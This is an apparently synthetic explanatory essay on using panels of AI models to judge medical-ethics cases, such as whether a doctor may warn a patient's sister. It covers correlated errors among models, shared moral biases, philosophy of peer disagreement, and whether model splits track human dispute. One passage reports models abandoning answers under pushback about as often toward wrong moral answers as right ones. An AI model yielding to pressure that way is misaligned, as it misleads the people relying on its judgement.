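The check therefore gives a minimum, and the real share of false answers can be much higher. On three of the datasets, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of the answers that two models both accepted were false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% false. Training a model to be consistent can make the check less useful, since a model that is consistently wrong never contradicts itself.

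A reviewer with time to read only some of the unanimous cases can start with those that came closest to disagreement. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less certain probe was to rejecting them. About 23% of the tenth nearest to rejection were false, compared with 10% overall. This method requires access to a model's internal activity, which most customers of commercial models don't have, and the researchers had to train the probes on claims with known answers.

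### What agreement is still worth

Disagreement remains useful even in the sceptics' own data. In Kohli's test, the nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. They split on the other 681, and the majority was wrong on 37% of those. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong only about 0.02% of the time, so unanimity is much weaker evidence than it looks. But an error was still four times as likely when the models split, and escalation depends on that difference.

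The panel made about 280 errors, only 29 of them in unanimous items. A person who read every split item would have seen about 90% of the errors, but would have had to read 68% of the items. In the earlier hospital example, a review is worthwhile if the chance of error exceeds 10%. By that standard, the committee would read the split cases and skip the unanimous ones, whose error rate was just under 10%. If errors were twice as serious, the threshold would be 5% and the committee should read everything.

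This also means extra judges can add almost nothing to a vote and still be useful for escalation. The last four of Kohli's nine judges added only about 0.2 effective votes. But a single dissent is enough to escalate a case, so each added judge is another chance to catch an error the others share, though it also makes false alarms more likely.

Agreement is better evidence of correctness for some models than for others. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied how consistently a model agrees with itself. The data came from participants in a graduate computer science course, who put hard science and mathematics questions to models 50 times each. In every setting, more consistent answers were more often correct, but the link was weak. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model but no more accurate than a smaller one. When at least 80% of its answers to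 a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Ding also found signs that GPT and Claude models share some of their confident errors. GPT-4.1 is now old, but the result is a reason not to treat repeated answers from one model as a second opinion.

Another reply to the sceptics is that a more accurate judge can help as much as a more independent one. In the worked example, with a correlation of 0.3, replacing the judge that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 5% of the time would cut false agreement from 2.5% to 1.7%. Keeping the weaker judge and lowering the correlation to 0.2 would cut it to 1.8%. More accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, but in this example the replacement would still reduce false agreement as long as the correlation stayed below about 0.47.

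Gorbett and colleagues saw this effect when they compared probes with the models' own answers. At the same rate of yes answers, false agreement was 9.1% for the probes and 13.3% for the answers. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, and their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

### From known answers to moral questions

All these studies use questions with an answer key or with human labels that stand in for one. The sister's case has neither, so a hospital shouldn't conclude that its five models are worth exactly two votes on confidentiality.

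The likely causes of shared error on factual questions also apply to moral ones, since the same training data and methods shape a model's answers to both. But developers write different rules for their models, which may make models from different companies more independent on values than on facts. Zhang and colleagues stress-tested leading models and found many requests on which the models diverged. But the researchers were looking for divergence, so their results can't show whether the models are right where they agree.

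There is some direct evidence that models lean the same way on moral questions. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) gave 15 models an adapted questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes. The models had consistent preferences that differed from those of ordinary people and from established moral theories.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, found that GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 all favored inaction more than a representative sample of 285 Americans did. In the sister's case, inaction means staying silent, so five models could all vote for silence partly because of this bias, even though each gives a respectable argument about consent.

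Models that differ from the public aren't necessarily mistaken. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and on that view the models might be more right than the people. An answer is more clearly an error when it depends on morally irrelevant wording. Cheung and colleagues found that models' decisions changed depending on whether "yes" or "no" stood for the same action. According to 404 Media, the average difference was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for four models. The bias may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, which would help explain why several companies' models have it.

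### Finding a moral blind spot

If models shared a moral blind spot, the case would probably look easy. The vote would be unanimous, and the reasons would be well written but all omit the same consideration. For example, all five models might treat a genetic test result as the patient's private information, while some families would say it belongs to everyone who shares the genes. If that view is missing from every rationale, a committee can't discover the gap by comparing the rationales, which already tend to resemble one another.

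*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' estimates of moral attitudes around the world with international surveys. The models tended to rate topics as more acceptable, and as less disputed between cultures, than the surveys indicated. The tested models included GPT-2 Large, which is very old, so the result illustrates how models can share an error but doesn't show that current models share this one.

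The contradiction check can be adapted to moral questions, but the two claims have to contradict each other. "Warning the sister is acceptable" and "warning the sister is unacceptable" are a better pair than "the doctor may warn the sister" and "the doctor may stay silent," which could both be true.

Contradictory answers may not reveal anything about a model's morals. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten recent models about 20 dilemmas, sometimes asking if they approved of an action and sometimes if they opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, often contradicted itself. Huang varied the wording and the order of the options separately, and traced most of the contradictions to a tendency to choose the word "no" and whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased on the simple check, but further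 tests found a strong preference for affirmative verdicts.

Models can agree because they share a bias toward the word "no". Huang's remedy is to let a model state its decision in its own words and have another model classify it. Two different classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. Collecting a panel's verdicts this way removes this one source of false agreement.

Changing one detail of a case can expose other problems. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tested whether models apply a single moral theory consistently to closely related cases. In the most extreme setting they were inconsistent 78% of the time, though the study used only a few scenarios. To test whether the models favor inaction, the hospital could describe a system that automatically sends relatives a warning letter unless the doctor cancels it. If all five models now answer that the doctor should let the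 letter go out, their earlier votes for silence may have depended more on avoiding action than on the patient's privacy. Someone who thinks acting differs morally from not acting could defend the switch, but the hospital would need to re-examine the models' original reasons.

Agreement among models may also be less firm on moral questions than on factual ones. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) looked at questions on which at least seven of nine models had given the same answer, then pushed the models to change it. On factual questions, they moved more readily toward the right answer than away from it. On moral questions, they moved about equally toward and away from the answer the benchmark labeled as right.

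The most direct test is to have the committee review a random sample of the unanimous cases blind. If the committee would reject 3% of the models' verdicts, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it would reject only 1%, the chance is about 63%, so rare errors need larger samples. Doctors and ethicists who learned from the same textbooks as the models may approve the models' mistakes, so the hospital should include among the reviewers patients and relatives who have lived with a genetic diagnosis in the family.

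## Whether a moral disagreement means that someone is mistaken

If five models split 3–2 on whether the doctor may warn the patient's sister, philosophers dispute whether any of them must be wrong. It seems obvious that at least two must be, and Condorcet's theorem assumes this. Philosophers also dispute how much anyone should learn from the mere fact that another judge disagrees.

### When an equal disagrees

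Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 a person and the other gets $45. They have been equally accurate over many dinners, and neither is tired or has drunk more than the other tonight. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. Philosophers call this position conciliationism, the view that you should become less confident when an equally reliable judge who has seen the same evidence disagrees with you.

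*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends a strict version, the equal weight view. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right in about 70 and would conclude that they were the better judge. But the friend has learned only that the two disagree, which is no evidence of superior skill.

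Christensen holds that I have to explain the disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute, so I can't conclude that my friend must have made a mistake just because my own reasoning shows that the answer is $43. If my friend's answer is $450 a person, more than the whole bill, I can dismiss it, because a common-sense check is far less prone to error than mental arithmetic. In the same way, an ethics committee can discount a model that says the patient agreed to the disclosure when the record shows a refusal, but it can't discount a model merely for reaching the other verdict.

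In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores the evidence the two people were assessing. If that evidence strongly supports a claim and only one of them reads it correctly, the equal weight view still requires both to move to the midpoint. Kelly would count both the original evidence and the fact that a competent person read it differently. In Kelly's example, a mathematician finds a valid proof and shows it to colleagues, who reject it one after another. The mathematician should become less confident, but the proof is still very strong evidence, and one colleague's doubt doesn't outweigh it. Peers' opinions outweigh the original evidence only when many peers judge independently.

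A doctor who sees only the vote has no reasons to weigh, so on both Elga's and Kelly's views the doctor should go by the vote. The views differ when a committee has read the rationales. On Kelly's view, one good argument from the minority can outweigh three verdicts. The worry that the number of verdicts will swamp the arguments hardly arises with five models, because their errors are correlated and they may be worth only about two independent votes. Elga also wants people to hear opposing arguments with an open mind. He and Kelly disagree about how far people should move toward the opposing view after hearing its arguments and finding them unconvincing.

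### Why peers are hard to identify in ethics

On the usual definition, an epistemic peer knows the evidence as well as you do and is as intelligent, careful and unbiased. Elga more simply defines a peer as someone you would expect, before thinking the question through, to be as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed. Past forecasts can settle whether two weather forecasters are peers, but nobody has a comparable record for confidentiality cases.

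The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that our beliefs on controversial moral questions fall short of knowledge. As Sherman presents the argument in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, none of us is in a position to regard our own moral judgement as more credible than anyone else's. According to the Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?*, this is because we have no independent way to identify moral experts, so we should treat anybody as a peer.

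Many people find this hard to accept. Fritz and McPherson, in *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics*, give homosexuality as an example of a contested subject on which holding firm seems natural. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argues that McGrath's key premise lacks support and is probably false. Sherman replies that we can sometimes tell that the other side is biased or otherwise at a disadvantage. He notes that even McGrath grants that William Wilberforce, who campaigned against slavery, could reasonably think himself better placed to judge it than its defenders.

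McGrath takes the lack of neutral ground as a reason to treat everyone as a peer, but Elga thinks it may leave the question of who is a peer without an answer. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of these issues, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion and doesn't count her as a peer. An objector might say that Ann should set aside the whole cluster of issues and judge Beth afresh. Elga answers that this would remove so much of Ann's moral outlook that she would have no definite opinion about Beth's reliability, and the equal weight view would then not settle how she should respond to the disagreement.

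Suppose a hospital admits to its panel only models that agreed with its committee on earlier confidentiality cases. By Elga's reasoning, the committee should take a later disagreement with such a model seriously, because the model and the committee have so much in common. But this selection also makes disagreement rarer, and it excludes any model whose whole approach to privacy differs from the committee's. The hospital would therefore learn about mistakes in applying its outlook but very little about faults in the outlook itself.

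Two peers can also both be poor judges. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* describes two people who know almost nothing about economics and disagree about whether Liberia's use of the US dollar weakens it. Once they compare their flimsy reasons, it becomes clear that neither has good grounds for a view, and both should suspend judgement. A panel that splits on the sister's case without knowing which disease she may carry could be in the same position, and it would need to find out about the disease before voting.

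### Counting sources instead of votes

The earlier figure of about 93% for a 4–1 majority assumes five independent models, each right 70% of the time, and a committee that initially sees a 50% chance that the warning is acceptable. If the four models that said yes all repeat one source, they count as one judge, and the vote is one against one. The probability of that split is 0.7 × 0.3 whether or not the warning is acceptable, so the committee stays at 50%.

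| Vote | Where the verdicts come from | Chance the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4–1 | five independent judges | 93% |
| 4–1 | the four repeat two independent sources, two each | 70% |
| 4–1 | the four repeat one source | 50% |
| 3–2 | five independent judges | 70% |
| 3–2 | the three repeat one source, the two are independent | 30% |

In the bottom row, the minority is probably right, because two independent judges outweigh three that share a single source. The table also undercuts earlier advice. If a review is worthwhile at a 10% chance of error, a hospital can skip 4–1 cases when the judges are independent, but when the four in the majority share a source, those cases need review as urgently as any others.

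Barnett shows in *Belief Dependence* that a second opinion can add nothing even if it wasn't copied from the first. In one example, two methods of telling a chick's sex are each 90% reliable and impossible to misapply. One person uses the first method and says female, while millions use the second and say male. An onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, even if the millions never met, because anyone who knew one of their answers could have predicted the rest. By Barnett's test, a second opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the first. Reliable judges will often agree, so independence needs a different test. Once you suppose that a given answer is true, learning one judge's verdict shouldn't change what you expect from the other.

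Elga and Kelly disagree about most of this subject, but both think that dependent opinions add little. Barnett quotes Kelly's remark that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". The philosopher Jennifer Lackey disagrees. Barnett illustrates her argument with a student who copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam. In her view, if the copier first checked the answer, or at least checked that the classmate was competent, their agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. If the copier simply parroted the answer, the copier was thinking irrationally and was never a peer, so no special rule about dependence is needed.

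Barnett accepts much of this but explains it differently. A student who checks the answer might have changed it, so nobody could have predicted the agreement with certainty. Suppose the classmate is right 70% of the time, and the copier catches half of the mistakes and never spoils a correct answer. They agree in 85% of cases and are both right in 70%, so an agreed answer has about an 82% chance of being right. Two independent judges who agree would reach 84%, so this kind of dependence does little harm. But the figure depends entirely on how well the copier checks, and in Gorbett and Jana's tests, asking a second model whether the first model's exam answer was correct worked barely better than chance.

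In another of Barnett's cases, a student rolls a die, copies a classmate's answer on one to five, and writes the opposite on a six. The student is right more often than not, and nobody can predict the answers with certainty, but the student's answers provide no information beyond the classmate's. A disagreement between the two shows only that the die came up six. If one model learned its moral views from another's outputs and its answers vary randomly between runs, a disagreement between the models may be no more informative.

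### Whether both sides can be right

The debate about peer disagreement usually concerns questions that have a fact of the matter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If morality is like that, and there is one true answer about warning the sister, then a split means that at least one model is wrong, though possibly by very little. Christensen describes two forecasters who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%. If they had to answer yes or no, they would give opposite answers. Two models could be just as close on the sister's case and still vote differently.

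Someone can also reason well and still be wrong, at least if the same evidence can support more than one level of confidence. Kelly is inclined to think it can. If I am 70% confident and you are slightly less so, we may both be reasonable, and neither of us has to change our estimate. Christensen doubts that people can accept this when much is at stake. In his example, two doctors weigh a simpler diagnosis against one that fits the data slightly better. One is 65% confident in the first diagnosis, which requires an excruciating treatment, and the other is 65% confident in the second. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for a doctor to tell a colleague, in effect, "Your estimate is as well supported as mine, but I'm going ahead with the painful treatment."

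The values at stake may instead be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them both. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be on a par, where neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. The usual test is to improve one option slightly and see whether it becomes the better one. Suppose a committee can't rank warning the sister against staying silent, and then a counsellor offers to support the patient through the disclosure, which makes warning a little better. If the two options had been exactly equal, warning would now be the better one. So if the committee still can't rank them, they weren't equal. Critics reply that the committee may just not know which is better, in which case somebody on the panel is mistaken.

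If warning the sister and staying silent are on a par, what a split among the models means depends on the question they were asked. Careful judges could give different answers to "What should the doctor do?" without error. But the five models were asked whether warning the sister is acceptable. When two options are on a par, a doctor may normally choose either, so the correct answer is yes, and the two models that said no are wrong. A hospital that takes parity seriously should ask about each option separately. If most models call both acceptable, there may be little left to dispute except who gets to choose.

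On relativist accounts, a moral claim is true only relative to a standard, such as a culture's. Sodoma (2023) describes the sort of case relativists have in mind, in which people with very different moral norms meet, argue and never reach a shared understanding. Both sides might then be right. But Robinson (2023) points out in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* that two people from the same culture could still disagree about what is moral there, and one of them would be wrong.

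Relativists also have to explain why people with different standards seem to disagree if each is saying something true, a problem Finlay discusses in *Disagreement Lost and Found*. One answer is that their attitudes toward the act conflict, but this fits people better than models, which may have no attitudes. Either way, the doctor has a practical problem, since nobody has told the models whose standard to apply. Naming one, such as the hospital's written policy, would narrow the disagreement to what the policy requires, but somebody must first defend the choice of that policy.

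### Robinson's three ways to respond

Robinson asks what an AI system should do when the people affected by its decision disagree morally. With other disagreements, the right approach is usually plain. If one person thinks the cinema is open and another thinks it's closed, their opinions are evidence about the cinema. If one wants to ski and the other to snorkel, there is no fact to discover, and they need a fair compromise. Moral disagreement could call for either treatment, or for a third:

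- **Moral solutions** apply a moral theory or principle and largely ignore who disagrees about what. The principle might be one that everybody accepts, such as a list of human rights, or one that people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.
- **Compromise solutions** treat people's views as claims to accommodate, for example through voting.
- **Epistemic solutions** treat people's views as evidence about what is right, and then act sensibly under the remaining uncertainty.

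Robinson finds moral solutions the weakest, because picking a theory that others reject is risky and looking for shared principles works only as far as people agree. Choosing between compromise and an epistemic method is harder. Compromise might seem more acceptable to the public, but an epistemic method can also give everyone an equal say, and neither guarantees that people will accept the result. An epistemic method aims at the truth, but people may not agree on what counts as good moral evidence.

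The compromise and epistemic approaches can lead to different recommendations from the same vote. A compromise between the five voters, who split 3–2 in favor of warning the sister, favors the warning. If the votes are instead treated as evidence from independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, the warning has a 70% chance of being right. Suppose that wrongly exposing the patient would be three times as bad as wrongly leaving the sister uninformed, with losses of 30 and 10. Warning her then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 30 = 9, and silence has an expected loss of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The epistemic approach therefore favors silence, even though silence is probably the wrong answer.

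Asking people which approach they prefer doesn't help either, because they may disagree about that too, and the system would need another rule to settle it. Robinson concludes that designers have to start with some approach and should choose the one with the least moral risk, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong and how bad that would be. This criterion doesn't always favor the same approach. A vote based on people's shopping records could be riskier than an epistemic method based on the considered views of moral philosophers, but better information about the voters could reverse the order.

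Robinson's compromises are between the people a decision affects, so they aren't an option for a panel of models. Fairness to the patient and the sister may call for a compromise because both have something to lose. The five models have nothing at stake in the clinic, so nobody owes them a share of the outcome. Their verdicts matter only as evidence or as a source of arguments. A majority vote among them can't replace a fair settlement between the patient and the sister, even if some of the models have been told to play those parts.

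### Models as witnesses

It is also unclear whether models can supply evidence in the way human advisers do. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that on most accounts testimony requires an intention to communicate, and current AI systems probably lack intentions. Some philosophers respond by broadening existing concepts or introducing new ones such as "AI-testimony". Bell would keep the existing concepts and treat models as if they were testifiers, much as scientists reason with analogies they know are imperfect. Questions about when to rely on human witnesses can then guide questions about when to rely on models, provided we attend to where the analogy fails.

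Kelly's work suggests that a model's verdicts can be informative even if it lacks intentions or beliefs. Kelly imagines an engineer who builds a machine to predict rain. When it enters a certain state, rain follows 70% of the time, which is about as good as the engineer's own forecasts. The machine's state and a colleague's opinion are then evidence in the same way, because each is a fairly reliable sign of rain. By this reasoning, a model could even be a peer in Elga's sense, which requires only equal chances of being right. But the engineer has spent years comparing the machine's states with the weather, and nobody can compare a model's moral verdicts with the moral truth. This lack of calibration is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a mind.

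Rodríguez‑López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, are more optimistic. They define a moral expert as someone who knows what people ought to do or can at least help them see their moral reasons more clearly, and they argue that some AI assistants could qualify. They don't think disagreement among experts rules this out, since doctors and lawyers disagree too, and the sensible response is to consult more than one, which supports using a panel. However, they also say that expertise requires understanding, and it is disputed whether language models have any. The second half of their definition, helping people see their moral reasons more clearly, is easier to meet. A committee can check whether a rationale helped it notice something it had missed, without first deciding whether the model is reliable or understands anything.

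### Escalating without settling what morality is

A hospital can reach some conclusions about escalation without waiting for philosophers to agree on the nature of morality. Whenever a panel splits on a grave case, a person has work to do that a majority vote can't replace. If there is one right answer, someone should look for the mistake. If the options are on a par, someone has to choose and answer for the choice. If moral truth is relative, someone has to say whose standard applies. If there are no moral facts, Robinson thinks compromise may be the only approach that makes sense, and the patient and the sister are the people who need to reach it. The reviewers need the rationales in every case, because they can't work out from the vote count which of these tasks they face.

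Unanimity doesn't settle the question on any of these accounts either. Five models might make the same mistake, favor the same one of two permissible options, or apply the same culture's unstated standard. There is therefore still reason to have people review a sample of the unanimous cases and to count verdicts from one source only once.

The error rate in the rule for when a review is worthwhile is harder to apply to moral questions. If two options are on a par, a committee can overturn the panel's choice without the committee or the panel being wrong. Two committees could also decide the same case differently without either making an error. A hospital that counts how often its committee overrules the models learns how often the people responsible would choose differently. That is useful to know, but it equals the models' error rate only if there is a right answer and the committee reliably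 finds it.

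## Whether models split on the questions that divide people

Suppose doctors, ethicists and families disagree about whether to warn the patient's sister. A hospital that escalates only split cases needs its five models to split on this one too. Models and people can agree or disagree in four combinations:

| | People mostly agree | People divide |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree | Nobody needs to look | A miss: the system takes one side of a dispute that nobody notices |
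| Models split | A false alarm: people review an easy question | The question reaches people, as intended |

A miss is usually worse than a false alarm, which leads only to one extra review. Even if the models' verdict is defensible, when all five models vote for silence, the hospital adopts one side of a question that still divides its patients, without anyone having chosen to do so.

Suppose people divide on 200 of 1,000 cases, and the panel of models splits on 150 of those and on 80 of the other 800. The panel then misses 25% of the contested cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The committee reads the 230 cases on which the models split, and about two thirds of them are contested.

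Neither overall agreement rates nor accuracy shows whether models split on the questions that divide people. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, leading models agreed with one another about as often as people did, but two groups can disagree equally often about entirely different cases. In Kohli's test, unanimous models usually matched the most common human label, but a label chosen by only 51 of 100 people would count as a match.

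### The disputed cases in Madur's panel

Philosophers have argued for decades over many of the 21 scenarios that divided Madur's five models, including pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, consensual cannibalism and the sale of body parts. Gemini 3 Flash approved of pushing the stranger, while the other four models rejected it, mostly because it uses a person as a means.

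This seems to support escalation, although Madur collected no human ratings. Madur's summary names gene editing of embryos, autonomous weapons and predictive policing among the disputed subjects, but the list of disputed scenarios contains only one of the ten contemporary dilemmas, about AI safety and the race for more capable systems. The models therefore agreed on the other nine, which include those three subjects as well as pandemic triage, geoengineering and encryption backdoors. If people divide on these, as public debate suggests, the panel failed to flag them.

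Ten of the dilemmas came in two wordings, and two of these, about a friend's fraud and a transplant, divided the panel in one wording but not the other. The famous cases probably appear often in the models' training data, and Madur suspects that some of the agreement comes from memorization. Memorization might also explain some of the splits, if models learned different sides of a well-known debate. A panel could then split on the footbridge dilemma but agree on a new one that is just as hard.

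Letting the models reason before answering raised agreement on the 21 disputed scenarios from an average of 5.4 of the 10 model pairs to 6.7. Agreement rose on 10 scenarios, fell on 4 and stayed the same on 7. Madur calls this result suggestive because it would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

A simpler explanation is that Madur picked these scenarios because the models disagreed on them without reasoning. Some of that disagreement was probably due to chance and would have shrunk on any second measurement. The 79 unanimous scenarios could only move toward disagreement, and in four of them a model did disagree with the rest. Across all 100 scenarios, Krippendorff's alpha barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.79. If reasoning does bring models together, it could increase the number of misses, because it doesn't reduce disagreement among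 people.

An earlier survey found a similar contrast between easy and hard cases. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. They asked each question in six forms and sampled several answers to each. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones.

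The exceptions were four commercial models: GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2. They had clear preferences in most of the ambiguous scenarios, and their preferences were similar, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between every pair. All four, for example, strongly favored refusing when a terminally ill mother asks for help to die. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that safety training, such as training on human preferences, gave models these leanings. Since developers now train nearly all leading models this way, the four are probably a better guide to how a panel of current models would answer than the uncertain majority. However, the researchers wrote the scenarios to be ambiguous rather than choosing ones that a survey had shown to divide people.

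### Real dilemmas with human votes

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compares models with actual human votes. The researchers took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with 51,776 commenters' judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma. They reworded the dilemmas to make it harder for models to recognize them, then collected as many model answers as there were human ones. For each dilemma they calculated

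distance = | share of people who answer "acceptable" − share of model answers that are "acceptable" |

If 16 of 32 people approve and 26 of 32 model answers do, the distance is |0.50 − 0.81| = 0.31.

The researchers also tested a council that pooled all the models' answers. Its average distance was 0.22, slightly better than the best single model's 0.23. The models came close to people when at least 90% of the commenters agreed. On the dilemmas that split commenters almost evenly, the distance rose to about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models. Chance explains only a little of this, since the share of heads in 32 tosses of a fair coin differs from half by about 0.07 on average. The models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

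Part of the pattern comes from how distance is measured. A model that always gives the majority's answer is 0.05 away from the human responses when 95% of people agree and 0.5 away when they divide evenly. A large distance on contested dilemmas therefore means that the models' answers are too uniform, not that they have picked the wrong side.

These figures can be used to estimate roughly how many contested questions a panel would miss. If the council's answers are 0.3 away from an even split, about 80% of them give the same verdict. Five answers drawn at random from that pool will all match about 33% of the time, compared with 6% for five people drawn from an evenly divided public.

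The distance doesn't show whether the council divides more often where people do. Suppose 80% of its answers match on contested dilemmas and 99% on settled ones. The council would greatly understate the human dispute, but a hospital could still find the contested cases by escalating whenever fewer than 90% of the answers matched. This works even if the council's percentages differ from people's, as long as it correctly ranks the dilemmas by how contested they are.

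The models' stated reasons were also narrower than the commenters'. The models' ten most common values made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for the commenters' top ten. To widen the models' reasons, the researchers gave each prompt a different set of values, drawn from those commenters had cited on similar topics. The average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most contested dilemmas.

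That last result needs replication, because it is smaller than the 0.07 that chance should produce with 32 answers. The values also came from the same collection of comments that the models were meant to match. A hospital would have to collect many people's reasons about similar cases before it could use the method. The models are now old, and Reddit commenters judging strangers are a poor substitute for people who know the subject.

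### Confident answers to hard trade-offs

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and compared their answers with people's answers in earlier studies. In one experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. Eight models, each answering the same 14 questions 60 times, did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time.

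This shows that asking one model repeatedly is a poor way to find human disagreement. It is weaker evidence about a panel of models, because each model can answer consistently and still disagree with the others. The two DeepSeek models always favored the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 always favored the lighter drinker. The DeepSeek models would therefore disagree with Llama 3.3 if the choice were between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker.

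Another experiment comes closer to testing a panel. It compared clear cases, in which one patient was better placed in every respect, with trade-offs that had divided people in an earlier study. The models nearly always matched people on the clear cases. On several of the contested ones, most models preferred the patient whom only a minority of people had chosen. For example, the models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more to time spent waiting. A majority vote among these models would have hidden the human dispute. A rule that escalates a case whenever any model dissents might have caught some of these cases, but the published percentages average the models together, so they can't be used to check this.

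Dickerson and colleagues also let the models flip a coin instead of choosing. The models rarely did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku did so more than the others. Adding the options "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. By contrast, the models that Mahajan and colleagues tested often answered "depends" when asked to choose between abstract values. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that says "depends" about privacy and health in general will also say so about a particular patient.

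Training on human decisions made four smaller models use the coin, but usually not in the cases where people did. They failed to choose it in more than 75% of the cases in which the person had, and more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a definite choice. People may also flip a coin for reasons that have little to do with how hard the question is. In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news article (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggests that some people do it to avoid responsibility.

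In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu found a gap between the difficulty that models report for a decision and the way they decide it. They ran four models 15 times each on three kinds of choice. A "taboo" trade-off sets a sacred value against money, such as worker safety against profit. A "routine" one involves no sacred value, such as higher pay against a shorter commute. A "tragic" one sets two sacred values against each other, such as worker safety against reducing pollution when the budget covers only one.

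| Trade-off | Average difficulty rating | First option | No decision | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.3 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | 4.9 | 26 | 31 | 3 |
| Tragic | 4.7 | 52 | 6 | 2 |

In earlier research, people facing tragic trade-offs chose each option about equally often. The models rated these decisions as difficult, but they picked the same option in 52 of 60 trials. A panel that compared only their verdicts would usually have found agreement.

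The first option in both tragic scenarios dealt with a direct threat to human safety, and Hubbard and colleagues suggest that the models follow a simple rule of putting safety first. The models may instead have favored whichever option came first. Across all three kinds of choice, they picked the first option in 138 of the 143 trials in which they made a decision. Swapping the order would help separate the two explanations. Kidd also calls the chatbots "now outdated" in the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?*.

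If a hospital used the difficulty ratings as the signal instead, its committee would receive routine questions, such as ones about commuting, along with the tragic trade-offs, because the models rated routine choices as at least as difficult as tragic ones. The ratings did separate tragic from taboo trade-offs well.

### Where model splits do follow human ones

The strongest evidence that a panel of models can find what divides people comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 published studies, with 100 texts from each. Thirteen models and the three researchers labeled the same texts separately, using the same written instructions. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers. Both the models and the crowd workers disagreed more among themselves on texts that divided the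 researchers.

Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to unclear texts and rules. When they clarified a vague set of instructions, people agreed more with one another and with the models. They recommend using disagreement among models to choose which texts people should review. This recommendation applies the argument for escalation in another field.

These results may conflict with the moral studies less than they seem to. People and models can both read a vague instruction in several ways, so both may split over it. But when a question is clear and people disagree because they rank privacy and health differently, five models with similar training may all rank them the same way and agree. If so, panels would be good at finding unclear questions but poor at finding clear questions on which people's values differ. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the stress test by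 Zhang and colleagues, which linked model disagreement to faults in written rules.

The study also has little human data. Its three coders could easily agree on a question that divides the public. If people divide 70–30, three chosen at random will all give the same answer 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). The coders were doctoral students in the same subject, which makes agreement even more likely. The human data from Machidon and colleagues have the same limitation, so they can't reliably show which moral cases are contested.

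### Human disagreement and costly error

People could review a machine's decision because the case is contested or because the decision is likely to do serious damage. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, shows that these reasons can select different cases. The study used 142,658 online comments, each with a known share of human raters who had called it toxic. A cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text estimated how likely each comment was to be toxic.

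Yadav found almost no correlation (−0.04) between the model's confidence and human disagreement. A useful model would give probabilities near 0.5, which indicate low confidence, to comments that divided raters. For example, the model put the chance that the comment "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" was toxic at 96%, but only 59% of the raters called it toxic.

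Yadav got a better signal by asking the same model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat, an insult or an attack on someone's identity. The signal was high when several of the answers were close to 0.5. It had a correlation of 0.60 with human disagreement, and it scored 0.75 at picking out the quarter of comments that most divided people, where 0.5 is chance. The model's confidence scored 0.46 on the same task.

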